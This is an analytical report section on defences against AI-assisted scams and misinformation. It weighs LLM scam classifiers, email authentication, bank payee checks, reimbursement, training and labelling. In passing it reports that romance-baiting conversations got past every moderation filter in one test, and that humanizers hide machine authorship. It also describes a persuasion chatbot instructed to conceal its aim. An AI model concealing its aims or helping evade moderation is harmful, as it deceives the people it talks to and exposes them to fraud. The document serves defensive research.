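Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, gave nine models 2,742 messages to classify as scam, clean or uncertain. The messages came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether something is a scam, from Google Images and from paid volunteers. Human annotators had already sorted the messages into the same three categories.

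With a simple instruction, the best model was an OpenAI model that the researchers call ChatGPT 4o1, which agreed with the annotators on 64% of the messages. It recognised 92% of the scams but only 58% of the clean messages, and its results imply that it labelled about 43% of all non-scam messages as scams. Smaller models did worse. Llama 3 8B labelled almost every message a scam and still agreed with the annotators on 48%, because nearly half of the messages were scams.

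An error rate of 43% would produce over 400,000 false alarms in the million emails. Ordinary mail should be much easier to classify, though. Many of these messages had already puzzled someone, the models had no information about the senders, and the annotators were uncertain about 29% of the messages. Volunteers also submitted 857 messages when asked for legitimate ones, but the researchers judged 279 of them to be scams. The results are a better guide to how chatbots handle doubtful messages that people paste in than to how they would handle ordinary mail. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

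The study also compared general models with a specialised one. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on some of the messages, and it classified 59% of the rest correctly. On 59,991 messages from a security company, its accuracy fell to 39%, while Llama 3.1 70B, a general model without this training, stayed at about 60%. A specialised filter may be cheaper to run, but its owner has to keep retraining it as scams change.

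Models may also make scams harder to detect by changing how the messages are worded. In their review, Chen, Wu and colleagues tested ten phishing detectors, and nine did worse on phishing written by models. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect classification), the best detector, SecureNet, fell from 0.78 on human-written emails to 0.53 on machine-written ones. The two sets of emails came from different collections, so machine authorship may not explain the whole fall. But the rewriting method clearly mattered, since SecureNet scored 0.74 on emails rewritten one way and 0.46 on those rewritten another way.

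Phishing is harder to detect partly because language models make legitimate emails sound persuasive too. Among human-written emails, phishing contained more persuasive language than legitimate mail, which detectors could use to tell them apart, but this difference mostly disappeared in machine-written emails. The detector PhishingV3 also tended to miss phishing that lacked urgency or a request to log in. A patient scammer can avoid using either, as in the romance-baiting conversations that got past every moderation filter in Gressel and colleagues' test.

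Fifteen of the 18 defences in the review work at least partly on the finished text. Three examine the offender's request to the model, which is useful only to a company that can see the request.

### Did anyone lose less money?

Accuracy on a test set doesn't show that a detector prevents losses, and companies rarely publish evidence that their detectors do. The Indian phone company Airtel comes closest, with a system it introduced to identify spam calls and block fraudulent links. According to Outlook Business' *Anti-Fraud Offensive Led to 68.7% Drop in Value of Financial Losses*, government data showed that losses on Airtel's network fell by 68.7% between September 2024 and June 2025, while cybercrime incidents fell by 14.3%.

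These figures imply that the average loss per incident fell by about 63%. If the system worked by keeping scams away from people, incidents should have fallen about as much as losses, but they fell less. A few very large thefts in September 2024 could explain the gap, and so could banks stopping more payments. We'd also need to know how losses changed on other Indian networks in the same months. If they fell by 60%, Airtel's system would explain only a small part of the decline on Airtel's network.

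Google mostly publishes counts of what it detects. Bawa and Parakh, in *How we’re using AI to combat the latest scams*, report that Google's improved systems catch 20 times as many scam pages in its search engine as before. Like a count of banned accounts, that number can rise even if people lose just as much money to scams.

Google also offers a feature that warns people during a phone call if the caller's speech resembles a scam. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes scam detection as "already helping millions of users", which counts users, not losses prevented. The phone analyses the call itself and sends no audio to Google, according to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*. This protects privacy but also prevents Google from learning from the calls whether people went on to pay. The feature was off by default at launch, which would make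 a trial easy. Google could invite a random half of users to turn it on, then survey both halves about their losses a year later.

### Telling readers that a machine wrote the message

A platform can label machine-written text instead of blocking it. Since August 2026, European Union law has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether such disclosure protects people from persuasion. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Opinions shifted by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. The label gave people almost no new information, since at least 98% of every group said they had been talking to an AI.

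A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue for and that it should hide its aim. This cut the shift to 6.3 points. A law could require such a disclosure from political campaigns, but a scammer or covert propagandist would ignore it. Some targets might also refuse to talk after reading it, which the experiment couldn't measure because everyone had to send at least two messages.

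Labelling text as AI-generated can lower trust in it without changing opinions. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), people rated labelled text as less accurate and were less interested in the policy it described, but their support for the policy didn't change significantly. This fits Gallegos and colleagues' finding on persuasion.

Labels can also make unlabelled falsehoods more believable, which researchers call the implied truth effect. According to the review of earlier work in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. In an experiment described in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labelling AI-generated pictures reduced belief in the false claims they illustrated. But it also made participants more receptive to false claims illustrated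 with human-made pictures, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled ones.

Even a small effect of this kind could cancel the benefit, because machines make only a minority of false content. Suppose they make 5 of every 100 false posts, and a label lowers belief in those five by ten percentage points. If belief in the other 95 rises by just over half a point, people end up believing more falsehoods overall. A label for misleading content avoids part of this problem because it can also cover falsehoods written by people, but someone first has to decide what is misleading.

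Warning people in advance has more consistent support. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) summarises a review of 24 trials with over 33,000 participants. Labels varied widely in their effects and sometimes backfired. Brief explanations of how AI generates text, or reminders that it makes mistakes, reduced the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. Most of the trials took place in the United States and Western Europe, under controlled conditions. Such reminders could also make people doubt accurate text, so a fair test has to include true statements.

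### Blocking, triage, investigation and measurement

Machine authorship alone isn't a sound reason to block a message, but a scam detector's flag can be, if the detector flags very few honest messages. Jabarian and Imas recommend setting a limit on false alarms first and then choosing the detector that catches the most within it. In the million emails, a detector at a limit of 0.1% would still flag 990 honest messages, so a provider might put flagged mail in a spam folder instead of deleting it. Authorship matters more where machine-written text breaks the rules, as on a site that accepts only human reviews. Even there, detectors may catch honest people who polish their own drafts with a language model more easily than cheats who use a humanizer.

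Triage (deciding what to examine first) can tolerate more errors. The scam detector that flags 1% of honest emails reduces a million emails to 19,100, nearly half of them fraudulent, and a provider can run slower checks on that many. Machine authorship could be one of the clues, but it is a weak one, because a fivefold rise from starting odds of 1 to 99 still leaves only about a 5% chance that an email is a scam.

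Dawkins and colleagues recommend that investigators combine evidence about authorship with other evidence, such as account names, how often accounts post and whether they act together. A watermark could also help a developer confirm that an intact message came from its own model. Detecting a watermark shouldn't be enough to accuse anyone, because the SynthID test wrongly found one in 5.4% of texts without a watermark.

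The best-supported use of detectors is measuring how much text is machine-written, because researchers who have checked a detector's error rates on similar text can correct the total for its mistakes. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) looked for machine-written pages among the sources that AI search engines cite. It first tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 from recent models, and neither made a mistake. The two detectors disagreed more in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, where GPTZero classed as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had flagged.

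Measurement also fails if spammers start disguising machine-written text. Suppose models write half of all spam, and spammers put that half through a humanizer that cuts the detection rate from 90% to 4%. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector would flag 2.5% of all spam. A researcher who corrected for false positives but still assumed a detection rate of 90% would conclude that models wrote less than 2% of the spam.

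## Stopping messages and payments: senders, banks and warnings

A humanizer can hide that a model wrote an email, but the scammer still has to get the email into an inbox and the money into a bank account. Mail providers, phone companies and banks control those steps, and they can act without knowing who or what wrote the message. They also don't need to know how much harm models add. If a bank stops a third of all scam payments, it stops about a third of the extra payments that models caused, provided those are as easy to stop as the rest.

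### Proving who sent an email

Email lets a sender put almost any address in the "From" line, but authentication makes forged addresses easier to catch. The owner of a web domain, such as a bank, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail and adds a cryptographic signature to each message. A mail provider can then reject a message that carries the bank's address but fails the checks.

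Since February 2024 Google has required anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts to authenticate them, avoid sending unwanted mail and make it easy to unsubscribe. Yahoo introduced similar rules at about the same time. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Google tightened enforcement in November 2025 and may now delay or reject messages that break the rules.

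Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%, according to Google figures quoted in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* by Valimail, which sells authentication services. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reported that an earlier requirement had already cut such messages by 75%. If the second fall started where the first ended, about 9% of the original number remained.

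But these figures count unauthenticated mail, much of which was probably honest newsletters from badly configured servers. They don't measure how many fewer people lost money. A scammer who can no longer forge a bank's address can register a similar domain that passes the check. Authentication doesn't stop mail from hijacked accounts either. Czybik and colleagues designed their phishing trial around an attacker who uses lookalike domains or hijacked accounts.

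### Limits on sending and limits on generating

A developer's rate limit barely affects a gang that sends one generic email to a million people, but mail providers handle every copy and can slow or block them. Switching to an open-weight model doesn't help the gang avoid this, because its emails to Gmail users still have to go through Gmail.

Personalised emails are harder to limit by volume. Heiding and colleagues estimated that filters start to block a domain after about 100 emails, so sending the 3,310 personalised emails in the Braunschweig trial would take 34 domains. At an assumed $10 each, the domains would add $340 to the roughly $100 spent on text and raise the cost per click from about 30 cents to $1.33. Most developers could not impose nearly as large an increase, but a criminal could still afford it. Someone who writes to 300 finance departments would need only three domains and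 would stay far below Google's threshold of 5,000 messages a day.

### Registering the names on text messages

A text message can display a sender name, such as a bank's, instead of a phone number. If a scammer uses the same name, many phones will show the fake message in the same thread as the bank's real ones. Singapore opened a registry of sender names in March 2022 and made registration compulsory on 31 January 2023 for every organisation that uses a sender name. Phone companies now label messages from unregistered names "Likely-SCAM".

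Scams by text message in Singapore fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, according to IMDA, the country's telecoms and media regulator. IMDA also reported a 70% fall in the three months after sender registration became compulsory.

Neither figure comes from a comparison with similar places that had no registry. In December 2021, scammers robbed hundreds of OCBC bank customers with fake text messages, so the first figure is measured from an unusually bad quarter. Phone companies also began scanning texts for scams in 2022, which may explain part of both falls.

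Even if the registry caused the whole decline, its effect on overall fraud was limited. Texts accounted for only about 8% of scam reports in mid-2022, so cutting them by another 70% would reduce all reports by less than 6%, and by even less if some scammers switched to other channels, as they probably did. Singapore's total scam cases didn't fall until 2025, when scams impersonating government officials rose by 123.6%, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). A registry of text-message sender names can't prevent scammers from impersonating officials by phone or in chat apps.

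### Capping how far a message can travel

WhatsApp encrypts messages, so the company can't read them to look for falsehoods. But the app counts how often people have forwarded a message, so WhatsApp can limit forwarding without knowing the content. In January 2019 it set a worldwide limit of five chats at a time. In April 2020 it reduced this to one chat for messages that had already been forwarded at least five times in a chain, and it soon reported a 70% drop in these messages.

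That count includes prayers and recipes as well as falsehoods. It leaves out people who got around the cap by copying the text into a new message, which resets the counter.

The effect of a forwarding cap depends heavily on the size of the chats. Suppose one in four people who receive a rumour forward it to as many chats as they can. If every chat has one other person in it, a cap of five means each recipient passes the rumour to an average of 1.25 new people, so it spreads. With a cap of one, the average is 0.25, and the rumour dies out. But if the chats are groups of 100 people, the average is about 25 even with a cap of one.

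*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (de Freitas Melo et al., 2019) simulated forwarding limits using data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The limits delayed the spread of messages considerably but didn't stop highly viral ones. A delay is useful if it gives fact-checkers time to respond before a vote. Forwarding limits do nothing against romance-baiting, where the scammer talks to each victim directly.

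### Checking the name on the account

When someone in Britain sets up a new payment, their bank checks with the receiving bank whether the recipient's name they entered matches the account number. If it doesn't, their bank warns them before any money moves. In 2019, the regulator ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce this check, called Confirmation of Payee.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) estimated the effect using scam payments from customers of those six groups. It compared payments into banks that had the check with payments into banks that didn't, counting only scams that the check might prevent, such as fake invoices and impersonation. A year after the starting point of late 2020, the value of these scams had fallen by 10% at banks with the check, relative to banks without it. The relative fall reached 17% in the following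 quarter, but by the second quarter of 2022 there was no discernible effect.

The early figures may be too high, because scammers moved to banks without the check. Suppose each group of banks receives £100 million of scam payments, and scammers then move £10 million from the banks with the check to those without it. The banks with the check receive £90 million and the others £110 million. Comparing the two groups gives a relative fall of 18%, but victims have lost just as much money. The regulator found signs of such a move. Banks without the check handled less than 5% of the value of fast bank transfers but received 15% to 20% of the value of the relevant scams.

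The check worked better on honest mistakes. The value of payments accidentally sent to the wrong account fell by 35% in the first full year. Scammers can get around the check by telling victims to expect a warning and ignore it.

The regulator then extended the check to about 400 more firms, and it now covers over 99% of fast transfers. Scammers have few unprotected British banks left to move to, so the effect may have grown. The regulator's more recent figure of two million checks a day counts only how often the check is used, so it doesn't show whether the effect has grown. The check also can't help much with fake investments, since the victim often pays the company they mean to pay.

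### Making banks pay for their customers' losses

Banks have a stronger reason to stop scams if they have to cover the losses. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most consumers who are tricked into sending money to someone else's British account, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank that received the money pays half. This gives it a new reason to look for mule accounts, which criminals use to collect and move stolen money.

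The most thorough evaluation is Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned. An APP, or authorised push payment, is a transfer that the customer makes. Frontier compared losses in the first year of the rule with losses in 2023, allowing for a peak each summer. It dated each scam by when the victim paid, and counted only scams reported within six months so that victims in both periods had the same time to report. Losses were 21% lower under the rule, or £73 million a year.

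The rule applied to every bank at once, so Frontier had no control group and instead looked at which banks had improved most. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut their rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. Banks with high rates had the most to lose from the rule, so this pattern is consistent with the rule causing the fall. But unusually high rates often drop anyway, and some of these banks had weak controls that they might have improved without the rule. Frontier's interviews offer some support for an effect. One firm called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls.

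UK Finance (2026) objected that its own count of reported losses from this kind of fraud rose by 19% in 2025. Both figures can be right, because UK Finance includes business and international payments, and its 2025 total contains older scams that probably began before the rule.

Investment scams take up to 18 months on average to be reported, and romance scam victims make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise what is happening. Frontier's six-month limit excludes many of these cases. Its estimate therefore applies mainly to quick scams, but language models could save scammers the most labour in slow ones.

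Some scammers may also have moved to international payments, which the rule doesn't cover. Losses on these payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused that whole increase, the net reduction in fraud would be only £34 million a year. Banks spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, so Frontier's estimated net benefit of £17 million to £29 million would become a net cost of £10 million to £22 million.

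That is a pessimistic case. Frontier couldn't tell how much of the increase was displacement, and fraud might have grown without the rule. If slow scams fell as much as quick ones, the reduction in domestic fraud would be £91 million rather than £73 million. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from about £59 million to £153 million, but Frontier's main estimate already includes most of these.

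Reimbursement helps victims even when it doesn't prevent a scam. Banks returned £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the losses that qualified, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Frontier found that the share of all losses reimbursed, including those that didn't qualify, rose from 54% to 65%. The scammer keeps the money either way, so refunds shouldn't count as a reduction in fraud.

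There is little sign so far that refunds make customers careless. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the refund rule, and banks rejected just 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care. Some banks told Frontier that the standard of care was hard to apply, so the low rejection rate doesn't prove that customers were careful.

### Holding a suspicious payment

A fast transfer reaches the scammer's account within seconds, and the scammer can move the money on before the victim starts to have doubts. British banks can now hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, as Grant Thornton's *Final guidance on delayed payments to prevent APP fraud* explains. The delay gives staff time to investigate and contact the customer, and weakens the false urgency that many scams depend on.

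Scam payments are so rare that banks trying to stop them can easily delay honest ones. After the reimbursement rule began, scams made up about £116 of every £1 million sent by fast transfer. If a bank held £1,000 of every £1 million and caught half the scam money, it would stop £58 of fraud and delay £942 of honest payments. That would still be useful if the bank released the honest payments quickly.

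There is little evidence on how much money the delays save. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, planned to assess them using surveys and data that firms supply voluntarily, and Frontier Economics left the delays out of its evaluation. A bank could run its own trial by randomly holding half of its borderline payments and comparing how many customers in each half later reported a scam. Scammers may respond to the delays by coaching victims on what to tell the bank, or by asking for several small payments that don't look suspicious.

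### Training employees to spot phishing

Many employers send staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this approach on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months in 2023. They randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked.

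The trained groups' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower. Averaged across the study's ten emails, the control group clicked on 13.8% and the trained groups on 12.0%. The choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of people clicked on a fake Outlook password notice, while about 31% clicked on a fake change to the holiday policy, with or without training.

Training that makes such a small difference barely protects an organisation in which one mistake is enough to let an attacker in. If 20 employees each receive one email and decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is about 95% without training and 92% with it. In Braunschweig, emails personalised by a model had a click rate 6.1 percentage points higher than generic ones, or 4.5 points higher among people with public information. Either gap is more than twice the reduction from training in San Diego, although the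 two workforces may not be comparable.

The result was weak partly because few people read the lessons. More than half of the training sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The separate annual training required of all employees had no measurable benefit. People who had completed it in the past month clicked about as often as those who hadn't done it for more than a year.

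An earlier trial at a large company, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), had an even worse result. Half of the employees saw a lesson after clicking on a phishing email, and 801 of them clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. Lain and Jost later found in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) that training can help a little, but mostly because it reminds people that phishing exists. A regular one-line reminder might therefore do as much good as a lesson and take much less time.

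### Logins that a fake page can't steal

Employers can also limit the damage from a click on a phishing link by having staff log in with passkeys or hardware security keys. The person's phone, computer or key stores a secret that never leaves it, and uses that secret to sign a one-time request from the website. The browser ties the signature to the site's exact address, so a fake page at a different address can't get a signature that the real site will accept, however convincing the email was. There is also no password to type in.

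Codes sent by text message offer less protection than security keys, because a fake page can collect the code and pass it to the real site within seconds. In *New research: How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking*, Thomas and Moscicki of Google (2019) described a year-long study in which text-message codes stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. No user who logged in only with security keys fell victim to targeted phishing.

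Google didn't assign security keys at random, and people who choose to use them are probably more careful than average. This difference matters less here than it would in a study of training, because a key works even when its owner is fooled.

An attacker can still look for a way around a secure login, such as a site that lets users fall back on a password, or malware that steals a session after login. Secure logins should also reduce business email compromise that starts with a hijacked inbox. They can't stop a finance department from paying a fake invoice sent from a lookalike address, or a romance-baiting victim from transferring their own savings.

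### Warnings and lessons about false content

Valenzuela and Herasimenka summarised a review in which brief advance explanations had a modest effect. If credibility ratings follow a bell curve, the typical person who had seen an explanation was more sceptical of misinformation than 57% to 67% of people who hadn't.

Most of the trials tested fixed text, so they can't show whether a warning would protect someone from a chatbot that answers their objections. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a chatbot and found that disclosing its hidden instructions halved its effect. But people learned from that warning exactly which side the chatbot would argue for, which they couldn't learn from a general lesson about AI.

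The effects of lessons can last for weeks, but they fade. Guess and colleagues (2020) gave people Facebook's tips for spotting false news. Among Americans, the tips widened the gap between belief in mainstream headlines and belief in false ones by 26.5%, and a smaller effect remained several weeks later. The tips made no difference in a sample from rural northern India. Maertens and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments with 11,759 people and found that text and video lessons could work for up to a month. The effects of games wore off sooner, and reminders made effects last longer. Most of these lessons were about misinformation in general, so the effects of lessons about AI may fade faster or more slowly.

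The lessons can also become outdated. The Payment Systems Regulator has continued to tell people that scam emails often contain spelling mistakes and poor grammar, but Hao and colleagues found that machine-written malicious emails contain fewer errors. Someone who relies on that advice might trust a fluent scam more than they otherwise would. Advice to call the bank on a number from its official website works however well the scammer writes.

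### The measures compared

| Measure | Step of the chain | Best evidence | Size of effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email authentication | Delivery | Google's before-and-after count | 65% fewer unauthenticated messages; effect on fraud unknown | Scammers can authenticate lookalike domains |
| Registry of text-message senders | Delivery, response | IMDA's before-and-after count | 70% fewer text-message scams in three months | Scammers can switch to calls and chat apps |
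| Forwarding caps | Exposure | WhatsApp's count and a simulation | 70% fewer highly forwarded messages | Large groups and copied text |
| Payee name checks | Loss | Payment Systems Regulator's comparison of banks | Relevant scams down 10–17% by value at first, then no discernible effect | Scammers move banks or explain the warning away |
| Mandatory reimbursement | Loss | Frontier Economics' before-and-after evaluation | Losses down 21%, or £73 million a year | No control group; slow scams and international payments left out |
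| Payment delays | Loss | No public estimate of the effect | Unknown | Delays honest payments; scammers coach victims |
| Phishing training | Response | Ho and colleagues' randomised trial | 1.7 points fewer clicks | Few people read the lessons |
| Passkeys and security keys | Loss | Google's observational study | No successful targeted phishing among people who used only security keys | No protection when victims send money themselves |
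| Advance warnings and lessons | Response | Review of 24 randomised trials | Credibility of falsehoods down 0.17–0.43 standard deviations | Fade within weeks or months; little evidence on chatbots |
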